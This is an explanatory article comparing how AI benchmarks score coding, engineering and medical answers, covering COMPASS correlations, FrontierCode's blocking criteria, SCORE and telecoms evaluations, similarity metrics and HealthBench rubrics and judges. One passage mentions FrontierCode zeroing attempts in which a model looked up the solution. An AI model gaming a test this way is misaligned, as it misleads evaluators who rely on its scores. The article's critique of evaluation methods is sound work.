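Codility's archive of 393,150 contest submissions allows a rough comparison between models and people. The team took each model's combined score for correctness and efficiency on a problem, subtracted the human mean, divided by the human standard deviation, and converted the result to a percentile using the normal distribution. On average, o4-mini-high scored at the 98th percentile, Gemini at the 96th and Claude at the 77th.

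These percentiles are unreliable because the human scores were far from normally distributed. On more than half of the problems, the median submission scored 0. On cartesian_sequence, for example, the human mean was 13.3 and the standard deviation 28.7, so the formula would put a score of 0 at the 32nd percentile. Yet 0 is the lowest possible score, and at least half of the submissions received it. Meaden and colleagues advise caution where the human scores are skewed. The contestants also worked under time pressure and could use any of more than 25 programming languages, and the archive has no quality scores for their code.

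### Do three scores measure three things?

HELM Lite dropped robustness partly because robustness correlated with accuracy. Meaden and colleagues checked their metrics for similar overlap. Across programs, correctness and efficiency had a correlation of 0.655, while quality had a correlation of only 0.089 with correctness and 0.022 with efficiency.

There is something odd about these figures. The paper gives the sample for each correlation as 3,200 programs, which is one model's output, and 0.655 is also exactly the correlation for Gemini alone. The "pooled" figure might therefore seem to be Gemini's by mistake. The published means, standard deviations and per-model correlations make it possible to check, because with equal numbers of programs per model

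pooled covariance = average covariance within models + covariance of the models' means

For correctness and efficiency this gives 474.5 + 271.3 = 745.8. Dividing by both pooled standard deviations, 28.2 and 40.3, gives a correlation of 0.656 over all 9,600 programs. The same calculation for efficiency and quality gives 0.024, which is close to the reported 0.022, whereas the figure for Gemini alone is 0.224. So the pooled correlations seem to cover all three models, which would make the match with Gemini a coincidence, and the stated sample size is probably wrong.

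The paper also reports p < 0.001 for all three correlations. This can't be right for the correlation of 0.022, since even 9,600 independent programs would give a p-value of about 0.03, and 64 answers by one model to the same problem are far from independent. A correlation that small is negligible whatever its p-value.

The team then rescaled the metrics so that each varied equally and ran a principal components analysis. This method treats each program as a point, with one axis per metric. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a weighted mixture of the metrics. The first direction would account for all the variation if the three metrics were copies of one another, while each direction would account for a third if they were completely uncorrelated.

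| Component | Share of variation | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.4% | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.118 |
| Second | 33.1% | −0.033 | −0.134 | 0.990 |
| Third | 11.4% | 0.708 | −0.702 | −0.071 |

The first component is roughly the sum of correctness and efficiency, and the second is almost entirely quality. The third is correctness minus efficiency, so programs that are correct but slow score high on it. For example, a program that is one standard deviation above average on correctness, one below on efficiency and average on quality scores almost 0 on the first component and 1.41 on the third.

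Meaden and colleagues treat this as confirmation that all three metrics belong in the benchmark. But a principal components analysis of rescaled metrics depends only on their correlations, so it adds no evidence to the earlier result. A low correlation also doesn't make a metric worthwhile. If the team had replaced the CodeScene grades with random numbers, those numbers would also have been uncorrelated with correctness and accounted for about a third of the variation.

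Correlations between metrics can differ depending on whether they compare models, as in HELM, or individual programs, as in COMPASS. Across the mean scores of the three models in COMPASS, correctness and efficiency have a correlation of 0.999, and either one alone would rank the models in the same order. Across Claude's individual programs, the correlation was only 0.50, so an engineer who has a correct program from Claude should still time it before using it. Three models are very few, but the example shows how a metric can be redundant for a leaderboard and still be needed for judging a particular program.

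### A third of the weight and little of the effect

Each metric has a stated weight of one third in the composite, but their effective weights are very different.

| Metric | Gap between best and worst model | Most it can move the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Efficiency | 57.6 | 19.2 |
| Quality | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The ranking depends mostly on efficiency, which accounts for 19 of the 26 points between o4-mini-high and Claude. Efficiency also puts o4-mini-high ahead of Gemini; averaging only correctness and quality would put Gemini first, with 93.5 against 92.4. With efficiency included, Gemini would lead only if quality had a weight of more than 54% and the other two metrics split the rest equally. The principal components analysis doesn't show how much efficiency matters because it first scales all three metrics to vary equally. Quality therefore accounts for about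 a third of the variation in that analysis, although it has little effect on the composite.

Min-max rescaling would give quality more influence, and Gemini would average 93 against 67 for o4-mini-high. But it would also give a 4-point gap in quality the same weight as a 58-point gap in efficiency, and the 4-point gap does not reflect a general difference in style.

The differences in quality grade between the three models come mostly from four of the 50 problems. On the other 46, the models' average grades are within two points of each other. o4-mini-high averaged between 41 and 48 for quality on each of the four, but passed every correctness and large-input test in all 64 attempts at them. On one of the four, even_sums_game, Gemini's programs had an average quality grade of 92.7 but passed 28% of the correctness tests and 16% of the large-input tests.

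Since the composite is an average, neat code earns points even when it does not work. On cartesian_sequence, Claude averaged 4.2 for correctness, 0.3 for efficiency and 90.7 for quality, for a composite of about 32. Meaden and colleagues see some value in such programs because a person may be able to read and repair them. That could be true in a team that reviews every line, but a customer who only wants to run the program has no use for it.

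### What a static-analysis grade can miss

Static analysis takes little computation and gives the same code the same grade every time, which a model judge may not. The faults behind a grade are more informative than the grade itself. CodeScene flagged functions with several separate chunks of nested logic in 66–75% of programs, depending on the model, and functions with too many branches in 65–74%. Deeply nested code was most common in Claude's programs, at 43% compared with 27% for Gemini's, although the two models' average grades differ by less than a point.

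Meaden and colleagues did not ask developers to rate the code, so it is unclear whether developers would find the higher-graded programs easier to maintain. It is also unclear whether a program graded 46 is one that a reviewer would reject or one that is merely dense. A direct test would compare the grades for a sample of programs with ratings from developers who had not seen the grades. Contest problems would be a poor sample because the solutions are short and self-contained, and nobody has to maintain them. Much of the work of maintenance comes from how new code fits into a large existing project.

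METR's maintainers reviewed patches to real projects and rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. An example from a benchmark built on such judgements shows why a tool that counts branches might not have caught the problems. The task was to add a LOG_WARNING function to a C++ project and send all warnings through it. For multi-line warnings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to standard error. The program's output is correct because LOG_WARNING currently writes there too, but if someone later changes where it writes, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the change. The rejected version has no extra branches or nesting, so its cyclomatic complexity is the same as that of an acceptable one.

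### FrontierCode: criteria from maintainers

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. The first version of the benchmark, from June 2026, had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

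The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and the model has to work out from the project itself much of what the maintainer wants. The criteria cover six qualities.

| Quality | Usual check |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Run the maintainer's tests |
| It breaks nothing else | Run the project's existing checks |
| It builds and follows formatting rules | Run the project's own commands |
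| The model's new tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| It touches only what it needs to | Limit the files and lines changed |
| It is readable and follows the project's conventions | Ask a model judge |

New tests for a bug fix are checked by running them on the code that still has the bug. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adapts the maintainer's tests to the names and wording in the submitted code, so that a good solution doesn't fail because it names a function differently.

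Each criterion is either a blocker, for which a maintainer would refuse the change, or a non-blocker, such as a minor point of style. With a weight w_j for criterion j, and x_j equal to 1 if the change meets it and 0 otherwise, the rule amounts to

score = 0 if the change fails any blocker; otherwise (sum of w_j × x_j) / (sum of w_j)

If a task has three blockers worth 20 points each and four non-blockers worth 10 each, a change that meets all the blockers and two of the non-blockers scores 80. One that misses only a single blocker would also score 80 under a plain weighted average, but in FrontierCode it scores 0. The blockers act as floors for each individual solution. A floor on a model's average efficiency would not have caught the individual slow programs in COMPASS. If COMPASS treated every large-input test as a blocker, more than half of Claude's programs would score 0, however neat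 they were.

Under this rule, one faulty blocker can turn a perfect score into zero. Lu and colleagues therefore had each task's author try to get a bad solution past the criteria, then write a valid solution quite unlike the reference one to see if the criteria wrongly rejected it. Each author also wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. By Cognition's own analysis, wrong verdicts were 81% less common than in other leading benchmarks. The company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from examining the criteria.

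### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) keeps the method and makes the tasks harder. On average, the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files than those in version 1.1. The tasks come from 55% more projects and now include security patches and performance improvements. The benchmark also has 43% more blocking criteria.

Many of the criteria test thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions do not state but a careful programmer would infer. For instance, the instructions may report a bug in one part of the code when a closely related part has the same bug, and the model should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because the reviewers found subtle faults in the originals. During one automated review, an AI agent found a security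 flaw in a project's published code, and Cognition reported the flaw to the maintainers.

| Model | Score in 2.0 (%) | Score in 1.1 (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
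| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points to 28, so FrontierCode would have more influence on an average after the update, even if its stated weight stayed the same. The top two models kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. The new version apparently tests something that the old one tested less, though the published scores do not show how much of the change came from larger tasks and how much from stricter criteria.

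Stricter criteria alone can lower scores a lot, because a solution has to meet every blocker. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, will meet all of 10 blockers 60% of the time and all of 14 only 49% of the time. The lower scores in version 2.0 therefore do not show that models have become worse at programming, and Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% does not mean that it gets more than half of its code wrong.

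The 45.5% score is not enough to work out how often Opus 5.5 cleared the blockers. It could have cleared them in 46% of attempts and met nearly every other criterion each time, or cleared them in 65% of attempts with an average score of 70% when it did. A team that wants changes it can merge and tidy up later would much prefer the second pattern. Such a team should look for the separate pass rate that Cognition defined in June, which is the share of solutions that clear all the blockers.

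Cognition ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort and lists each model's highest score, which may come from a level that a customer can't afford. It reports the cost per attempt next to the score but does not combine them. Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end of the Pareto frontier for score and cost, and GPT-6.1 Sol is among the models at the cheap end, with a particularly good score for its price. The speed of the program can be a blocker in FrontierCode, so the score includes efficiency in the COMPASS sense but not the cost of running the model.

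Other organisations treat the score as a measure of general coding ability. Artificial Analysis runs all 132 tasks three times per model and gives the result a 15% weight in its overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge and runs every model in the same harness, the software that prompts the model and carries out its actions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition used different harnesses for different models in its own runs of version 1.1.

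Both organisations also describe a blocker unrelated to the code itself, which sets an attempt's score to 0 if the model looked up the solution. A score of 0 in FrontierCode can therefore mean that the program crashes, that the model copied the answer, or that a working change sends half of a warning through the wrong function. A firm with its own style rules might accept the last of these, but it would need the results for each criterion to do so.

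## Engineering questions: telecoms, energy and natural hazards

An evaluator can't test advice on protecting a substation from floods by running it like a program, so they have to compare it with a reference answer, check it against sources or ask someone to judge it. Three frameworks for technical questions combine these methods differently, and none merges its scores into a total.

*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) grades answers about natural hazards and infrastructure without a reference answer, because few such questions have one. Its 1,412 questions come from templates filled with 40 professions, seven hazards and US counties prone to those hazards. For each question, a search program found the five most relevant abstracts in a collection of about 600,000 climate-related records. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote answers from the abstracts, and GPT-4o and the small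 open model Qwen3-8B judged them.

*Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 32B on 105 questions from a textbook on wireless communications. About 40% of the questions were calculations. The researchers wrote short reference answers from the textbook's solutions manual, and each model answered every question 20 times.

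The third framework is for chatbots that advise on renewable energy. In *Methods and Instruments for Determining the Reliability for LLM and RAG Systems*, Strahonja and Oreški (2026) propose three dimensions: answer quality, accuracy of attribution to sources, and robustness. They list metrics for each but provide no test questions, test no models and give no formula for combining the results.

### Checking answers against their sources

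SCORE's main metric is specificity. A language model splits an answer into single claims and picks out every mention of a hazard, location, time frame or intensity. Three judges label each detail "yes" if the abstracts support it, "no" if they don't, and "n/a" if the claim doesn't mention it, and the majority label counts. The four types of detail have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Over the types that the answer mentions,

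specificity = sum of (weight × share of claims supported) / sum of weights

Suppose the abstracts support four of an answer's five mentions of the hazard, one of two mentions of the location and neither of two time frames, and the answer says nothing about intensity. Its specificity is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9, or 0.64. Leaving out the time frames would raise the score to 0.73, and an answer that names only the hazard, with support, would score the maximum of 1. Although the metric is called specificity, it penalises unsupported details but not missing ones.

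GPT-4o's answers scored higher than Gemini's with either judge. Wizwand's web page *RAG Question Answering on SCORE domain-specific hazard response dataset (test)*, which collects the published results, lists 61% for GPT-4o and 55% for Gemini with GPT-4o as the judge, and 58% and 45% with Qwen as the judge. GPT-4o's lead was larger with Qwen, so bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain the lead.

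An abstract can also support a claim that is false, and Shomee and colleagues state that specificity does not test whether a claim is correct. Strahonja and Oreški likewise separate attribution from answer quality. Two of their attribution metrics are citation precision, the share of cited passages that support the claims, and citation recall, the share of main claims that have such support. If an answer makes five main claims and cites one source for each of four, and three of those sources support their claims, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. An answer could score perfectly on both and still be out of date, for example if it cites a grid standard that the regulator withdrew last year.

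SCORE also tries to measure whether an answer depends on the supplied abstracts. It lists the claims in the abstracts, removes them one at a time and records how much less probable the answer becomes:

use of claim i = confidence with all claims − confidence without claim i

Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If it falls from 0.250 to 0.245, the claim's contribution is 0.005, or 2% in relative terms. The average relative contribution was 1.6–1.7% for GPT-4o's answers and 1.3–1.4% for Gemini's, though some individual claims contributed almost 10%.

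These figures are hard to interpret. GPT-4o and Gemini did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers computed them with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The scores therefore measure how much those smaller models would rely on each claim when producing the same text. Scores from Llama and Qwen had correlations of about 0.8 with each other, but scores from Gemma 2 9B had almost no correlation with them. The average also covers every claim in the abstracts, so a search that returns a lot of irrelevant material lowers the average even if the model used everything relevant.

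### Relevant but generic

SCORE measures relevance by having a language model write, from the answer alone, five questions that the answer could address. The relevance score is the average similarity between these questions and the real one. Shared keywords would inflate the score, so the model first replaces terms such as "wildfire" and "electrical grid" with placeholders.

With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o and Gemini scored almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.68. With Qwen as the judge, Gemini scored higher, at 0.83 to GPT-4o's 0.73. Shomee and colleagues conclude that relevance and specificity need separate scores, since a generic answer can be relevant to almost any question on its topic. A relevant answer can also be false, and a model will reconstruct much the same question from an answer that recommends raising a transformer by 20 centimetres when the flood maps show that it needs two metres.

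The framework also scores readability, based on sentence and word length. 1,375 of GPT-4o's 1,412 answers fell in the hardest band. The researchers consider difficult prose appropriate for professionals, but an operator preparing for a hurricane might prefer answers that are easier to read.

### When the human graders disagree

Ten people checked SCORE's metrics on 50 answers, with two grading each answer. Kappa in the table measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

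| Detail | Two people agree | Kappa, two people | Person and GPT-4o agree | Person and Qwen3-8B agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Time frame | 52% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |
| Intensity | 78% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |

For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.22 between two people, 0.33 between people and GPT-4o, and 0.32 between people and Qwen. For use of the abstracts, it was 0.35 between two people and 0.43 between people and the metric. Shomee and colleagues consider the metrics reasonable proxies for human judgement because they agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

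That reading is generous, because with 50 answers a correlation of 0.22 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The graders may not have shared an idea of relevance that a metric could match. The researchers also don't say whether any of the ten graders were engineers.

The graders disagreed, for example, about an answer on ice storms in Richland, South Carolina, "over the next 30 to 50 years", a time frame that none of the abstracts contained. The human graders marked the time frame as supported, GPT-4o marked it as not mentioned and Qwen marked it as unsupported. Qwen was right by SCORE's definitions, but its label counts as an error in the comparison with the human graders.

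### Comparing answers with a textbook

When a reference answer exists, an evaluator can measure how close a model's answer comes to it. Caraus and colleagues used three kinds of metric. The first kind measures word overlap. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR matches individual words. The second kind measures similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For the third kind, a model judge compared each answer with the reference and graded it from 0 to 10.

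Gemma did better than DeepSeek on all the measures. About 40% of its BLEU scores were above 0.6, compared with 5% of DeepSeek's, and its average cosine similarity was 0.4, compared with 0.3. It also received more high grades from the judge. Caraus and colleagues first describe the judge as a separate model, but later as the same model that wrote the answers. If each model graded its own answers, the grades partly reflect how strict each model is.

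A telecoms engineer cannot tell from any of these results how many answers were right. An average similarity of 0.4 could come from a few excellent answers and many useless ones, or from correct answers worded differently from the references. Some references are very short, such as "pager, TV broadcast" in one of the prompt's examples, and a model that gave the same answer in a full sentence would lose points for the extra words.

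### Three meanings of robustness

All three frameworks test some form of stability, but they vary different things.

| Framework | What the evaluator varies | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE | The wording of the question | The meaning of the answer |
| Telecoms study | Nothing; the model answers the same question 20 times | The answer's wording, meaning and grade |
| Renewable-energy framework | Repeated, similar, unfamiliar and hostile questions | The system's answers, the accuracy of its confidence and its refusals of unsuitable questions |

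In SCORE, answers to the original and reworded questions had a similarity of 0.86–0.89 for both GPT-4o and Gemini. In a second test, which they call perturbation, Shomee and colleagues changed the hazard or location, which should change a good answer. Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, which the researchers attribute to more generic advice. The second test is a useful check on the first because a model that gave the same advice about every disaster would be perfectly robust to rewording.

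The telecoms study calls its version of stability "consistency" and measures it by the standard deviation of the scores across runs. DeepSeek was more stable in wording, with over 70% of its BLEU deviations below 0.1, while many of Gemma's were above 0.15. But Gemma was more stable in meaning and in the judge's grades. So even with one definition of stability, which model is more stable depends on the metric.

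Strahonja and Oreški's third dimension is much broader and includes calibration, which HELM scored separately from robustness. A chatbot that gives consistent answers but never refuses a question outside its competence would do well on one part of this dimension and badly on another, and a single robustness score would hide the difference.

Stability also doesn't measure whether the answer is right. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard*, part of an unrelated framework with the same name, states that a model's predictions are expected to be equivalent but "not necessarily correct", and reports accuracy alongside consistency.

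A phone on a train moving at 250 km/h uses a frequency of 1,800 MHz. The maximum Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by the motion, is the speed times the frequency divided by the speed of light. The train's speed is 69.4 metres per second, so the maximum shift is 417 Hz. A model that uses 250 metres per second by mistake gets 1,500 Hz. Suppose model E makes this mistake in all 20 runs, while model F makes it in four and answers correctly in the other 16.

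| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 0% | 80% |
| Pairs of runs that agree | 100% | 66% |
| Standard deviation of grades (10 if right, 0 if wrong) | 0 | 4 |

Model E is perfectly stable and always wrong. If the two models behave in the same way when the question is reworded, an equal average of correctness, agreement between runs and agreement under rewording gives E 67 and F 71. A geometric mean would give E zero. HELM's robustness tests and pass^k, a metric for AI agents that requires success in every attempt, avoid the problem by giving credit only for correct answers.

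A single test question with a known answer will reveal E's error. But an engineer who doesn't know the answer and asks the model twice as a precaution will get 1,500 Hz both times, and may well trust that result more.

### Similar wording, wrong answer

Similarity metrics would probably not catch the mistake either. In technical writing, one number, unit or word can reverse the meaning of a sentence that otherwise matches the reference.

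| Reference | Wrong answer in similar words | Right answer in different words |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum Doppler shift is 417 Hz | The maximum Doppler shift is 1,500 Hz | About 0.42 kHz |
| The antenna gain is 12 dBi | The antenna gain is 12 dBd | 9.85 dBd |
| The plant shall stay connected for at least 150 ms | The plant shall stay connected for at most 150 ms | It must not disconnect in the first 0.15 seconds |

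(The units dBi and dBd compare an antenna with different reference antennas, so 12 dBd is 2.15 decibels more than 12 dBi. The connection rule is invented.)

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (Gai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines "factual consistency" as the share of the reference answer's words that also appear in the model's answer, leaving out common words such as "the". For the Doppler question, the wrong answer contains four of the five remaining words and scores 0.8, while "About 0.42 kHz" contains none of them and scores 0. The paper measures "accuracy" by cosine similarity. These two metrics make up 45% of a weighted total, on which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat DeepSeek-v3 by 0.6104 to 0.6088. That gap is not good evidence that Gemini's answers were more factually correct.

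Cosine similarity handles quantities badly, although it is meant to recognise different wordings of the same meaning. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. They checked, for example, whether a model places "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models averaged 68% correct on such comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The best reached 75%, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which both the telecoms study and Gai and colleagues used, reached 70%. For 19 of the 24 models, similarity scores correlated more strongly with the spelling of numbers than with their size. MiniLM was one of the five exceptions, but its scores were still only weakly related to numerical distance.

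Their tests used short phrases, and a wrong number is an even smaller part of a full answer. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues planted errors in correct answers to test whether metrics would detect them. In their example, the mildest error changes the date the US Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, leaving 74 of the 76 words unchanged. Model judges gave lower scores as errors accumulated, but a metric that splits answers into claims and checks each one tracked the errors more closely.

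Similarity metrics are also weak at assessing reasoning. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026), an embedding model grouped statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, mainly by surface features instead of physics. Similarity metrics are still useful for detecting off-topic answers, but they may do no better than counting shared words where factual accuracy matters, according to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025).

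A simpler method works for calculations. A program can extract the number and unit from an answer, convert them to the reference answer's unit and accept any result within, say, 1% of the reference. If the reference were 420 Hz, the program would accept 0.42 kHz and reject 1,500 Hz. About 42 of the 105 telecoms questions involve calculations or derivations, and this check would suit those with a numerical answer.

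### What practising engineers would need to supply

Domain fit is harder to automate, and the difficulty starts with writing the questions. The Richland question asked how ice storms would affect coastal protection in Richland County, which is well inland. The model told the user, supposedly a wastewater specialist, that the concern was "well-founded". An engineer would have pointed out that the county has no coast, but SCORE has no metric that rewards this correction, and its relevance score might even penalise it. Using questions from engineers' own projects would avoid most such cases. Evaluators could then deliberately add a few questions with false premises or missing data.

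For each question, an engineer would need to record the acceptable range of values, the assumptions behind it, and the edition and clause of any standard that applies. Strahonja and Oreški list specialised terminology, grid standards and changing regulations among the demands of their field, so someone would also have to review the answers whenever a rule changes. Their framework covers only text and leaves out numerical data and calculations. A test for engineers could hardly leave these out, since sizing a cable or setting a protective relay depends largely on calculation.

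The engineers should also decide in advance which faults, such as a wrong unit or a breach of a safety clause, would count as blockers like those in FrontierCode. At least two engineers from the relevant field should grade each answer blind, with some answers written by their colleagues mixed in, as in METR's review of patches. They could grade a small trial batch first and settle their disagreements before grading the rest. SCORE's graders agreed on the time frame in only 52% of cases. With agreement that low, much of the difference between two models' scores could come from who graded them.

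## Medicine: grading answers by clinicians' criteria

Medicine has large tests in which practitioners decide in advance what a good answer must contain, while few engineering tests do this. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 after working with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations about health. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a model judge grades it against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation (Pombal, Rei and Martins, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

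Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, OpenAI's word for dimensions. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a UK government version of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

OpenAI also made two subsets that separate models to very different degrees. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-5 (with reasoning) outscored GPT-4o by 67.2 to 32.0 on the full set, 46.2 to 0.0 on Hard, and 95.7 to 88.7 on Consensus. In a plain average of the three scores, Consensus would contribute far less than the other two to the gap between the models.

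### Points gained and lost

A criterion is worth up to 10 points or, if it describes a fault, carries a penalty, according to TechRound. The score for one reply is

score = (sum of points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

Inspect Evals illustrates the formula with a woman who has type 2 diabetes, fears needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. The first reply in the table comes from that illustration, and the other two are invented.

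| Criterion | Points | Complete reply | Complete reply with an invented fact | Accurate but short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
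| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 22) | | 22 | 14 | 11 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The reply with the invented fact scores higher than the short one because its points for coverage outweigh the penalty. But if the invented fact were an insulin dose, the short reply would be safer.

A single reply can have a negative score. For example, a reply that explained the need for insulin, invented a fact and met no other criteria would score −3/22, or −0.14. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations with equal weight, then sets the average to 0 if it is negative.

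Some other medical benchmarks do not let coverage offset a dangerous error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores a reply 0 if it contains any safety-critical error. Otherwise, the score is the share of positive points the reply earned. PhysicianBench tests AI agents on tasks with health records and has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases. An agent gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

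### How often the judge and the physicians agree

HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To check such judges, OpenAI collected physicians' own decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of one criterion and one reply.

GPT-4.1's grades had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". It is a better measure here than simple agreement because the physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A judge that always chose "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

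Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the judge and physicians and between physicians. On a simple count, the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, so the range presumably comes from a stricter measure. Two people who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in 65% of cases, so even 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4. The judge may therefore be about as good as another physician, but that is a low standard when physicians agree only modestly more often than chance would predict.

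Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions could therefore reduce disagreement a little, but missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

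Changing the judge can change HealthBench scores a lot, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model judged it. Inspect Evals reran 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and o1 scored 0.180, compared with 0.08. Other settings may have contributed to these gaps, which are far larger than the standard errors of about 0.02.

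### The worst of several answers

An average score can hide rare but serious failures. OpenAI therefore also calculated worst-of-k scores for HealthBench. The evaluator collects k answers to each question, keeps the lowest score and averages these minimums over all the questions:

worst-of-k = average over questions of min(s_1, s_2, …, s_k)

Suppose model G scores 0.60 every time, while model H scores 0.70 in 95% of its answers and 0 in the other 5%. H has the better average, 0.665. But H has only a 44% chance (0.95^16) of giving 16 answers without a failure, so its worst-of-16 score is 0.44 × 0.70, or 0.31, while G's is still 0.60. If scores were only 0 or 1, worst-of-k would equal pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts.

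Worst-of-k suits a service that answers the same kind of question thousands of times, because some patients will get the bad answers. But the judge's errors also tend to lower the worst score. If 16 answers were equally good and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of the 16 scores would be about 0.09 below the average.

A high score for the best of several answers is no substitute for measuring the worst one. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that the best of several answers from the base model scored close to that model's average, but this does not tell us how bad the worst answer was. The paper also reports that an average can hide damage from training. One round of training raised the average on HealthBench Hard from 22.2 to 33.2, but the score on a subset of the questions fell by about 51 points, and the developers discarded that version.

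### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests models on questions from clinicians. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, according to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026). Of these tasks, 236 ask for advice on care, 147 concern research and 142 involve writing, such as discharge notes. In 191 tasks, the clinician was trying to make the model fail.

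The scores below include an adjustment for length.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, without reasoning | 57.8 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 59.1 |
| MDIA | 62.7 |

The figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a different medical model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. MDIA is a system of linked agents that the company TietAI built on Google's Gemini models. Its lead of 3.7 points over ChatGPT for Clinicians is weak evidence that it is the better system, because the standard error of MDIA's score alone is about 2.3 points.

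The two may also have received different inputs. In 115 of the tasks, the clinician's last message is a follow-up, such as a request for a table of the foods a diet allows. Some test software gives the model only this message, without the earlier ones that identify the diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that giving MDIA the full conversation raised its score by about six points. They could not find out which method OpenAI had used.

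Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on the original HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and adjusts the scores on both for length. It gives each model one attempt at every HealthBench task, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and four attempts at every HealthBench Professional task, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

### Does a rubric reward listing every point?

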